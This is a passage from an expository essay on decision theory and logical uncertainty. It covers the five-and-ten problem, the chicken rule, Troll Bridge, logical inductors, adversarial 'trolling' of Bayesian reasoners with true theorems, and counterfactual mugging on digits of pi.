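If the proof system is sound, the agent never has to carry out the threat. A proof that it will not take the $10 would lead it to take the $10, making the proof's conclusion false, so no such proof exists. The agent can't prove spurious payoffs either. It can prove from the universe program that if A = 10 then U = 10. If it could also prove that if A = 10 then U = 0, the two would together prove that it does not take the $10. The agent can therefore prove only the correct payoff for each bill, and it takes the $10. In Slepnev's version, the same agent also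 takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so the rule is useful beyond the five-and-ten case.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how much an agent's choice can depend on such a rule. The agents in this model can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a statement is provable. For each act, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose it tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. If it could prove that it will not take the $10, every payoff for the $10 would be provable, so it would record 0 and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, it does take the $5. Now suppose it tries 10 first for both bills. A proof that it will not take the $10 would make it record 10 for that bill and take it, assuming ties go to the larger bill, so a sound system has no such proof. The agent records the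 true payoff of 10 for the $10 bill and takes it, whatever it records for the $5 bill.

Trying the highest payoff first protects the agent's choice much as the chicken rule does. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a narrow class of agents, no other search order guarantees the best result if the designer knows only the acts and the possible payoffs.

The rule has drawbacks, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. Under the obvious probabilistic version, the agent takes any act to which it assigns probability zero. In one framework for probabilities over mathematical statements, this may only raise those probabilities to infinitesimal values. Garrabrant also warned that the rule assumes a system that draws every conclusion available to it. A system that misses some conclusions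 might never prove "I take the $5" but might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The rule would not catch the second statement, and a spurious argument could still use it.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem in which the chicken rule itself leads the agent to a bad decision. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10. Under the chicken rule, the agent crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, and stays if it assigns staying a probability of zero. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the higher expected value, and stays if they are tied. It is certain of anything it can prove. A troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

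The agent can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10.
2. Then the expected value of crossing is −10, which is worse than staying, so I would cross only because of the chicken rule.
3. In that case the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would yield −10.
4. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore guarantee that crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, crossing yields −10.

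So the agent stays, certain that the bridge would have exploded. But if its proof system is sound, the chicken rule never takes effect, and an agent that crossed for ordinary reasons would have got 10 points. The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point.

In the original form of the troll problem, from *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, the payoff depends only on the agent's act and on whether Peano arithmetic is consistent. Act 1 pays 10 if it is consistent and 0 if it is not, and act 2 pays 5. This version therefore avoids the complaint that the troll is unfair because it reacts to the agent's reasons as well as its act. The agent takes act 1 only if it can prove that act 1 pays 10. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so act 1 would pay 10, but a similar argument lets the agent prove that taking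 act 1 implies a payoff of 0, and it takes act 2. The post was a response to Garrabrant's conjecture that proof lengths could be used to tell real counterfactuals from spurious ones.

A commenter on the bridge story thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because to cross, the agent would have to prove that crossing is a good idea, and so prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski agreed that staying put is somewhat excusable for an agent that acts only on proofs, but less so for an agent that uses probabilities, which should be able to weigh a small risk that its logic is unsound against a gain of 10. Demski also compared the case to chess, where a player judging a move has to work out its consequences without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise, a move can look mad merely because the player never makes it.

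However, dropping the chicken rule lets the ordinary spurious proofs back in. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) shows how hard it is to find an alternative. It argues that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. This argument favours EDT, but the post also calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning" because EDT agents behave foolishly there.

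More recent work has moved away from agents that need proofs before they act. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents will preserve their own properties over time. It uses versions of UDT that maximise expected utility, because Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for earlier attempts with proof-based agents. This helps with the question of whether an agent can trust its future self, but Troll Bridge suggests that it will not be enough for evaluating untaken acts, because the agent that refuses to cross also maximises expected utility.

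### Whether a determined agent has a choice

Chris Leong locates the fault in the question. Leong holds that a fully specified, deterministic agent has only one possible act, and concludes in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) that this act is the only answer to what the agent should do. In the five-and-ten problem, knowing that the agent maximises its money is already enough to fix the act. A real decision problem requires erasing some information about the agent, so that several agents fit what remains.

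For the two bills, Leong would have the agent forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected winnings are then

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p,

which is highest when p is zero. Every value of p describes a possible agent, so nothing contradictory enters the calculation and no spurious proof can arise. Leong regards the chicken rule as a way of acting as though one had forgotten, without actually forgetting. If no erasure yields a set of consistent alternatives, Leong thinks there is no decision problem to solve.

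Demski objected in the comments that the five-and-ten problem is sound as it stands. On Demski's account, a designer receives a world with a hole where the agent will go and has to choose a program to fill it. The program must know its own code and must take the $10 through reasoning that also works elsewhere. The designer has several programs to choose from, even though each will do only one thing once in place. Some programs act on spurious proofs and others, such as those with the chicken rule, do not, so the difficulty lies in particular agents rather than in the problem.

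Demski also doubted that erasure explains much. There are so many ways to choose what to forget that a rule for choosing correctly might be as hard to find as a theory of counterfactuals. An example in Leong's own post supports this. Suppose that in transparent Newcomb an agent that takes one box is then offered a choice of $1,000 or $2,000, while an agent that takes both is offered a choice of nothing or $10 million. If we erase the fact that the agent wants money, taking both boxes could lead to either nothing or $10 million, but if we keep it, only one act may be consistent. Leong treats all the choices as a single policy, which works but requires a judgement about the problem that does not come from erasure.

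Leong replied that moral theories such as virtue ethics also leave a great deal open, and that the proposal was at an early stage. Any successful rule for erasing would at least produce consistent situations, and it is easier to justify caring about those than about impossible ones. (Leong later softened the position, treating consistent alternatives as an especially useful model of counterfactuals and not the only one.)

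Much of the disagreement between Leong and Demski came from their different starting points. Leong imagined being given a complete description of a world, including the agent, and having to judge whether the agent chose well. Demski imagined having to write the agent. They eventually agreed that they mainly differed over what to investigate first, though Demski still worried that no theorist can describe the whole world from outside it.

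Demski is right about the designer's problem, which has a known answer that some programs find. Leong is right that a complete description of one program that takes the $5 does not determine what would have happened if it had taken the $10. That question is underspecified until someone states what else may differ along with the act, and the five-and-ten agent goes wrong by using "if" statements to answer it anyway.

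### Supposing that one is a different agent

Functional decision theory asks an agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This could be true, since agents of that kind are possible.

Schwarz has three worries about supposing mathematical falsehoods. First, mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but there they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if functional decision theory recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million and would contain a round square. Second, the agent's probabilities would stop obeying the usual laws, because it would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while doubting something they imply. Third,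 if we suppose that the theory gives a different answer to one problem, it is unclear whether we may hold fixed its answers to all the others.

Schwarz's alternative avoids the impossibility, but the five-and-ten agent knows its own program, so it can suppose that it is another kind of agent only by setting that knowledge aside. This raises Leong's question again of what to forget. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a precise answer. The agent numbers its decisions and, for each act available at the current one, imagines a copy of itself that differs only in immediately taking that act at that decision. It then does what the most successful copy does. The copy that takes the $10 provably gets $10, and because the copy is a different program, its act doesn't contradict what the agent knows about its own choice.

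A commenter noted that this works by restoring a clean boundary between the agent's decision process and everything else. The boundary is harmless when the agent is only choosing between two bills, but it causes problems when the world contains copies of the agent. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar method, in which the agent asks what payoff other programs would get in its place. The method would evaluate the acts correctly in this model, but Benson-Tilsen wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning about their own code. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, replacing only one with a program that cooperates doesn't change the other's choice, so the method recommends defecting, as CDT does. To recommend cooperation, it would need to specify which other parts of the world change with the agent, which is the hard part of the original question.

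### Why calling counterfactuals subjective is not enough

Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there is no fact about what would have happened, and that counterfactuals are just something agents invent. They note that the five-and-ten problem looks easy from outside because we have already solved most of it by dividing the world into an agent and everything else. An agent inside the world is not given that division, and may have no uniquely correct way to make it.

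They deny that this dissolves the puzzle. To dissolve a question, one has to show that it rests on a mistake and explain why it seemed to make sense. Calling counterfactuals inventions doesn't explain why people's inventions lead to good choices and the formal agent's do not. Someone who is certain of taking the $10 may have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5, but these do no harm because the person still takes the $10. The formal agent has equally absurd ideas about taking the $10, and they lead it to take the $5.

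In a comment on *Decision Theory*, Shmi argued that the agent should examine its algorithm, see that it takes the $10, and stop there, since anyone who took the $5 would be a different agent. Nesov replied that the agent examines its algorithm in order to decide, and need not go along with what it finds. The chicken rule depends on this freedom to act against the finding. The finding itself also matters, because an agent that found that it takes the $5 and stopped there would take the $5.

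## Checking whether ideals of mathematical reasoning can hold together

The agents in the five-and-ten problem acted on what they could prove. An agent also has to bet on mathematical statements that it has neither proved nor disproved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of a computer whose program you know. You might be unsure of its output because it depends on a coin toss you did not see, or because it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which you have not calculated. You have to look at the coin to find out how it landed, but you can find the digit just by thinking for long enough. Logical uncertainty is the second kind, uncertainty about mathematical or logical facts that are already determined but not yet worked out.

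Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. Let φ be the claim that the digit is a 7. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. If φ is true, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The idealisation that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of what it knows is called logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950.

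It is unclear what would count as a satisfactory way for a reasoner with limited time to assign a probability to a mathematical sentence φ. Researchers have therefore often listed the properties that a good method for assigning these probabilities should have, then checked whether any method could have them all.

### Three requirements that conflict

Let P be a rule that assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic. Three requirements seem natural:

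- Certainty of theorems: P gives 1 to every sentence that Peano arithmetic proves and 0 to every sentence that it refutes.
- The laws of probability: for any sentences A and B, for example, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).
- Computability: a program can calculate P for any sentence.

Suppose that some P satisfies all three. A program could then use it to build a list of sentences:

1. Go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, starting with an empty list.
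2. Let C be the conjunction of everything on the list so far, and suppose that P(C) is positive. Take the next sentence, A. Since P(C and A) + P(C and not A) = P(C), at least one of these two conjunctions has a positive probability.
3. Add A to the list if P(C and A) is positive. Otherwise, add "not A". Then move on to the next sentence.

For every sentence, the finished list contains either that sentence or its negation. It contains every theorem, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and is never added. It is also consistent, because any contradiction would follow from finitely many sentences on the list, and their conjunction would have probability 0. The program would therefore produce a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it a few years later, rules out any such program if Peano arithmetic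 is consistent.

A shorter proof shows that the problem comes from self-reference. Gödel's methods allow a sentence to refer to itself, so let R be the sentence "P(R) is at most one half". Because P is computable, Peano arithmetic can verify the value of P(R). If that value is at most one half, Peano arithmetic proves R, so P(R) should have been 1. If it is more than one half, Peano arithmetic refutes R, so P(R) should have been 0. R makes P wrong in the same way that a contrary person makes an announced prediction wrong by doing the opposite.

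This proof does not use the laws of probability. As Demski notes in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, certainty of theorems is already impossible for a computable assignment, so allowing the probabilities to add up wrongly would not help.

### Early responses

One response is to give up computability. In 1964 Haim Gaifman described what it means for probabilities to be coherent across all the sentences of a logical language. Coherent probabilities are, in effect, probabilities over all the consistent ways of making every sentence true or false. He also proposed that a reasoner's belief in a universal claim should approach certainty as it sees more of the claim's instances confirmed. Marcus Hutter and colleagues, in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), proved that probabilities can have this property together with several other attractive ones. But Sawin and Demski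 showed in 2013 that no program can even approximate the assignment Hutter and colleagues had defined, so it is a poor standard for any reasoner that has to compute its beliefs.

Ian Hacking started from the limited reasoner instead. His *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) relaxed the rule that B must be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, so that it applies only once the reasoner knows of the implication. This also required weakening the Dutch book argument, which holds that anyone who breaks the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Ellery Eells later pointed out that a bookmaker can get anyone to accept such bets merely by knowing a logical fact that they do not. Both philosophers wanted a test that people would fail for reasoning badly, but not for being unaware of theorems that are hard to derive.

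Garrabrant and colleagues regard Hacking's approach as close in spirit to their own, but object that relaxing the rule does not tell the reasoner what to believe before finding a proof. A reasoner could follow the relaxed rule and still be almost sure, for no reason, that a remote digit of π is a 9, when most people would say the probability should be about 10%.

### Misleading someone with true theorems

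Perhaps a reasoner could start with computable probabilities and become certain of each theorem when it sees the proof, using Bayes' rule to update its other beliefs. Demski's post shows that somebody who chooses which theorems to prove can then push the reasoner's beliefs up and down at will, without ever asserting anything false. Demski calls this trolling. The simplest version is due mainly to Garrabrant and makes four assumptions:

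- The reasoner's probabilities are computable.
- They obey the laws of probability as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned.
- They give no theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability of zero.
- When the reasoner sees a proof of a theorem, it updates on that theorem and nothing else.

Let x be any sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The troll lowers it as follows:

1. Find a theorem t that has a probability of at most one half given x. There must be one. Otherwise, every theorem would have a probability above one half given x and every refutable sentence a probability below one half, so a program could tell theorems from refutable sentences. A sentence like R shows that no program can.
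2. Prove "if x, then t" to the reasoner. This is a theorem because t is.
3. The reasoner rules out the cases in which x is true and t is false. These made up at least half of the probability of x, and the reasoner rules out no cases in which x is false. The odds on x therefore fall by at least half.

If a reasoner starts by giving x a probability of 50%, that probability falls to 33% or lower, then to 20%, then to 11%, and is below 0.1% after ten such proofs. To raise the probability of x, the troll does the same to "not x". Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is cut into a few pieces that can be reassembled into two balls of the original size. The paradox follows from the axiom of choice, so learning about it may make people doubt the axiom.

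Demski's main theorem concerns a reasoner that updates on the fact that t is provable and believes that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this general claim about itself. A troll can lower the reasoner's belief in x if the reasoner is unsure whether arithmetic refutes x, and raise it if the reasoner is unsure whether arithmetic proves x. The troll can insert further theorems into any series of updates so that the probability of some sentence never settles.

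The troll can mislead the reasoner about sentences that somebody will later prove or refute, as well as about undecidable ones, where errors might matter less. Demski worries more that mathematicians might troll themselves by looking at proofs in an unlucky order.

Someone suggested to Demski that the reasoner should consider where its evidence comes from, just as you would treat balls from a ball pit differently if you suspected someone was choosing them to mislead you. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski sketches a result suggesting that trolling is fairly easy, even for a troll with too little computing power to halve the odds each time. This rules out some workarounds.

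### A prior that resists trolling

Sam Eisenstat, who devised Troll Bridge, found a way round it by changing what the reasoner updates on. Demski describes the solution in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It adapts an earlier prior of Demski's, which, as the mathematician Jeremy Hahn explains, picks sentences at random, favouring short ones, and skips any that contradict earlier picks. Checking for every possible contradiction requires an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, as *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* points out. Eisenstat checks only for contradictions that involve "and", "or" and "not", which a program can find with a truth table. The prior works like this:

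1. Give every sentence φ some positive chance, μ(φ), of being drawn.
2. Draw sentences one after another, and throw back any that contradict the earlier ones.
3. Treat the result as the order in which the world will announce truths. When the nth proof arrives, update on "this is the nth sentence to be announced".

As long as φ is undecided, either φ or its negation could be the next sentence drawn, so the probability of φ stays between μ(φ) and 1 − μ(not φ). The troll can no longer push a belief as far as it likes, because Eisenstat has dropped the fourth assumption. The reasoner's beliefs also converge to a limit that depends on which theorems are eventually announced but not on their order. If every theorem of Peano arithmetic is eventually announced, the reasoner becomes certain of them all in the limit.

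Eisenstat's prior gives useful protection only to sentences singled out in advance. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* noted that, because the chances add up to 1, only finitely many sentences can have a chance above any given size. For example, fewer than 100 can have more than 1%, and a troll may still be able to swing the reasoner's belief in almost any other sentence between 1% and 99%.

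Another reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* said it helped convince them that a Bayesian approach cannot work for reasoners embedded in their world. The result doesn't show that, since Eisenstat's reasoner is itself Bayesian. It does suggest that a Bayesian reasoner needs beliefs about how it learns theorems, as well as about the theorems themselves.

### Prices that nobody can exploit

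Garrabrant and colleagues still require the reasoner to be computable, but require it to be certain of theorems only in the limit. Their reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences each day and revises them as it learns more. They treat the probability of a sentence φ on day n as the price of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process releases proved sentences over time, and by day n it might, for instance, have released every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

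Traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n². A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true or false to sentences, counting only assignments that obey the rules of "and", "or" and "not" and agree with what the process has released so far. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

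Suppose that the process releases "1 + 1 = 2" on day 10, and a trader buys one share of it every day. In one market the price stays at 50 cents for ever. In another it is 50 cents up to and including day 1,000 and $1 after that. The trader's lowest valuation at the end of each day is then:

| Day | Price always 50¢ | Price corrected after day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −$4.50 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | $5 | $5 |
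| 1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 2,000 | $1,000 | $500 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50. If the price never changes, the trader's profit grows without limit, so that market is not a logical inductor. If the price is corrected, the profit stops growing at $500, and this trader does not exploit the market, even though the price stayed wrong for 990 days after the proof appeared.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents together cost $5. At least one sentence must be true, so the shares are worth at least $10. A trader could exploit a market that offered these prices for ever, so the prices in a logical inductor must eventually be consistent with logical relationships even among undecidable sentences.

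To prove that logical inductors exist, Garrabrant and colleagues had to resolve a circularity in which traders respond to the day's prices and the prices depend on the trades. They require each trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. As with public forecasts, continuity guarantees a fixed point, here a set of prices that the trades would not push any further. Their algorithm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one, giving each a budget and giving less weight to those later in the list. Each day it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount, which prevents that trader from exploiting the market. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

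The same method deals with sentences like R, such as "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise would leave no stable price. If traders' trades vary continuously with the price, a stable price exists, and for large n it is close to 50 cents on day n. This removes the contradiction because the price on day n no longer has to be right. The process can later release a proof that settles the sentence, and the price can then move to $1 or $0.

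### What holds in the limit and what fails on any given day

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 requirements from earlier writers. They designed their algorithm to meet two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and proved that ten others follow. Every price converges, and in the limit theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, undecidable sentences have probabilities strictly in between, and the laws of probability hold. This is compatible with the impossibility proof because no program can compute the limit, and the prices computed on any given day are imperfect.

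A logical inductor can also become confident in statements before they can be proved. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input n but takes longer and longer to run as n grows. For each n, running the program proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2, though the proof may be enormous. The probability the market gives this claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if nobody could finish running the program on n until long afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's results that he came to trust others that were still unproved. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict a sequence of very remote digits of π, the market's probability that a given digit in the sequence is a 7 approaches 10% as the sequence goes on.

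However, there is no general way to calculate how long a theorem's price takes to get close to $1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. One could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a margin at which the price is still too low after the deadline. The first search succeeds if the sentence is a theorem. Otherwise, the price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. No program can decide which sentences are theorems, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

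Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices on finitely many days. The criterion therefore places no restriction on what a reasoner believes during any finite period, however long.

Gaifman's requirement is one of those their algorithm cannot meet. If arithmetic proves that the program above outputs 0, 1 or 2 for each particular input, but cannot prove that it does so for all inputs, the price of the general claim stays below $1 forever. They show that no method can be computable, have a coherent limit and meet Gaifman's requirement. The algorithm is also extremely slow and cannot concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

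### Two obstacles to making decisions with it

Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether logical inductors can reason sensibly about impossible suppositions. In 1993, before anyone had fully proved Fermat's last theorem, a mathematician might have said that if it were false, there would be elliptic curves with an unexpected property. A logical inductor might have similarly reasonable beliefs before a proof arrives, but the researchers could not guarantee this.

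In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant described how this causes trouble for decisions. One obstacle is that an agent does not observe the results of actions it does not take. Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor to choose between the $5 and the $10, and takes whichever has the higher expected payoff conditional on being taken. A trader with most of the market's money could bet that taking the $10 would turn out badly, using contracts that are cancelled if the agent does not take it. The bet lowers the expected payoff of the $10, so the agent takes the $5 and the contracts are cancelled. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day, so the agent can go on taking the $5 forever, as it did when it relied on spurious proofs.

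A commenter suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of each action above some minimum. Someone replied that this would not make the rich trader lose money, because its contracts are still cancelled unless the agent sometimes takes the $10. The same person thought that proof-based methods could solve this simple case, but not cases where the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

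The agent could instead take a random action now and then, and learn that the $10 is better. This is risky if some actions are disastrous. It can also lead the agent to learn the worse action when its payoff depends on a prediction of what it will do. Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the probability that its logical inductor assigns to the agent taking the $5. If it nearly always takes the $5, it gets about $105. But the inductor cannot predict the random choices, so when the agent occasionally takes the $10, it gets about $110. The agent therefore learns to take the $10, the inductor's probability for the $5 falls to nearly zero, and the agent ends up with about $10.

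A predictor that could foresee the random choices would remove this difficulty, but another would remain. Suppose that the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, while the predictor considers both equally likely. If the bit is 1, the agent receives an extra $100 provided that the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which is worth (0.5 × $5) + (0.5 × $110) = $57.50 on average. But when the bit is 0, taking the $5 earns the agent $5 less than taking the $10, and when it is 1, nothing the agent does affects the prediction. The agent therefore learns always to take the $10 and gets only $10.

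Garrabrant compares this to poker and to keeping secrets. Alice hides low cards for the same reason in the card game described earlier. An agent that did not yet know the bit would want to commit to the better policy, so it would prefer to replace its own decision theory. UDT finds that policy by going back to the agent's prior, but Garrabrant saw no way to do this with a logical inductor, because its beliefs do not come from updating a prior.

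### Solved or replaced

Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a partial solution. The sentence R shows that the original requirements cannot all be met, so the researchers replaced certainty of theorems with certainty in the limit and solved the new problem. The replacement is a good one because so many of the older requirements follow from a single criterion that was not designed to produce them individually.

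The new criterion avoids the inconsistency of the original requirements, but it does not determine what probability a reasoner should give to an unproved statement today. Two logical inductors can give completely different answers on any given day, and they can disagree forever about undecidable sentences. Eisenstat's prior gives a definite answer every day, but only after someone has chosen the chances μ.

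People still cite Garrabrant's post on the obstacles to making decisions. Comments on LessWrong linked to it in June and September 2025 and in January 2026. The June comment was on a critique of futarchy, a proposal to choose policies using conditional betting markets. Futarchy also cancels bets on policies that nobody adopts, so traders can misjudge those policies without losing money. The links are evidence that people still find the obstacles relevant, but not that the obstacles remain unsolved.

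## Finding the assumption that fixes the answer when the coin is a mathematical fact

Counterfactual mugging is harder when the uncertainty is logical. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a digit of π. Omega tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on an even digit. Unlike a coin, which could have landed the other way, the digit could not have been odd. Nesov regards the two cases as essentially the same and leans towards paying in both.

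### How much the prior already includes

Let q be the prior probability that the digit is odd (it is in fact even). By the same calculation as for the coin, paying is worth 10,000q − 100(1 − q) dollars on average, so it is better than refusing when q is above 1/101, or about 1%.

| What the prior includes | q | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | 50% | $4,950 |
| A calculation of its parity that is 95% reliable | 5% | $405 |
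| A calculation of its parity that is 99.9% reliable | 0.1% | −$89.90 |
| The digit itself | 0% | −$100 |

The agent should pay if its prior reflects complete ignorance of the digit or only a rough calculation of it. It should refuse if its prior includes the digit or a very reliable calculation of it. Nesov's statement of the problem does not specify which prior to use, so it does not determine an answer.

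This gap is easy to miss with an ordinary coin. Demski points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that in the usual story Omega announces that the coin landed tails, and readers supply the 50-50 prior themselves. They all supply the same one because the coin is fair and there was a time before the toss. In a comment on *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging*, the assumption is explicit, and the agent cares equally about the two worlds "by fiat". But when the coin is a mathematical fact, such as a digit, there was never a time when it was unsettled. Reasoners differ only in how much they have calculated, and no particular amount of calculation is the natural place to start. Someone with a pencil might never reach the 10,000th digit, while a computer finds it almost at once.

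A commenter asked Nesov whether one should also pay if the offer depended on whether 0 is even. Nesov replied that the principle is the same, although changing such a basic fact would disturb far more of what the agent knows. His reply is hard to accept, because a reasoner that assigns more than a 1% probability to 0 being odd is unlikely to have sensible views about Omega either.

Nesov also suggested treating the position of the digit as random. About half of the known digits of π are even, so q is one half, and the alternative to an even digit is that Omega picked a different position in the same π, where the digit is odd. This works if Omega chose the position without regard to the digit. Another commenter worried that Omega could look up an even digit first and take the agent's money every time. If c is the probability that Omega cheats like this, q falls to (1 − c)/2, and paying remains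 better until c exceeds about 98%. Nesov stipulated that Omega does not cheat, and a complete statement of the problem must also include that stipulation.

### What Omega has to work out

Omega's task is also unclear. Suppose the game concerns the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Omega has to decide whether to hand over $10,000, so it needs to know what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. It cannot find out just by running the agent's program, because a program that calculates the digit will always find that it is odd. Nesov therefore has Omega find the part of the code that calculates the parity, replace the result with "even", and run the rest.

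A commenter objected that the result is more or less arbitrary because it depends on how Omega's program picks out the part to replace. If the reward were large enough, an agent that knew Omega's program would rewrite its own code to get the result it wanted. The same commenter noted that a different question has an objective answer, namely what the agent would do if told that the digit was even. Omega only has to run the agent on that message. But an agent that checks the digit for itself would discover that the message was false.

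In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, someone proposed that Omega compare proof lengths. If the digit is odd, "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses" are both provable, and Omega would believe whichever has the shorter proof. Another participant asked why an agent should lose money just because the digit has a very short proof. Proof length had also been an unreliable guide to counterfactuals in the troll problem. One participant concluded that stating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it.

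Omega can avoid impossible suppositions by predicting early enough. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum proposed a version in which nobody can calculate the digit at first, but everybody can later. While the digit is still unknown, Omega makes an ordinary forecast of the probability that the agent will pay if the digit is even. Using Nesov's amounts, Omega later pays out $10,000 with that probability if the digit turns out to be odd, or asks for $100 if it is even. An agent that initially considers odd and even equally likely, and reliably pays, can expect to gain $4,950.

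### Building an agent that knows more than its builder

One argument that a very capable agent should keep an ignorant prior comes from *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, which describes a program that cannot calculate the millionth digit of π and has to write a successor that can. The successor will face Omega's offer, and the original program will receive the winnings. The original only has to decide whether the successor pays if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the original considers both equally likely, it should accept. The successor will then have to pay even if the digit's parity is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

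Researchers discussed this conflict at a September 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, they wanted an agent to inherit a "logical prior" over mathematical statements from creators who could not do the calculation. The agent would pay Omega, but if offered a simple bet on the digit, it would calculate the digit and bet accordingly.

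Their first attempt assigned probabilities to theories that have no short proof of a contradiction. They built each theory up one axiom at a time, but could reach a point where adding an axiom produced a short contradiction and so did adding its negation. Their second attempt scored theories by the share of consistency checks they pass. This scoring made Peano arithmetic "counterfactually imply" both that it is consistent and that it is not.

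The third attempt generates random proofs, favouring short ones, and discards the invalid ones. To evaluate an act, the agent looks at the valid proofs that start from that act and end with a payoff, and uses the share that end with a particular payoff as the probability of that payoff. These shares add up to 1 even in a theory that contains a falsehood, such as "the billionth digit of π is even", so the agent can average over true and false theories. It still needs a weight for each theory, which the notes take as given.

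A reader of the notes objected that the agent's choice seems largely arbitrary until someone specifies what it means to test a logical counterfactual. Another participant shared this doubt but preferred to explore the idea before worrying about whether it was the right approach. The random proofs provide one definite test, but the objection still applies because Omega could use a different test, which could change the agent's best choice.

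### The price of an earlier prior

An agent could instead take its prior from an earlier stage of its own reasoning. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) tries this with a logical inductor, a market-like reasoner. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy. That policy can use the beliefs the inductor reaches after running longer. If the digit is too hard to calculate at the early stage, the agent pays.

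To make the agent pay on easier digits, a designer has to have it choose its policy at an earlier stage. The agent then takes "crazier possibilities" seriously and needs longer to reach sensible policies. Demski calls this a dirty trick, partly because it gives no guidance on how early the stage should be. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski adds that thinking longer is a kind of updating. An agent that avoids updating on mathematics therefore has to rely on beliefs it has barely examined, and logical induction guarantees almost nothing about their quality.

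Even a reasonable prior can become expensive if the agent never revises it. In Demski's 2024 post, Omega returns every week with the same offer about the same coin, or the same digit of π. An agent following UDT pays each time, which costs $5,200 a year, because if the offer was worth accepting once, it is worth accepting again. Some people would happily keep paying, but Demski expects many to feel they are wasting money on a world that is not real.

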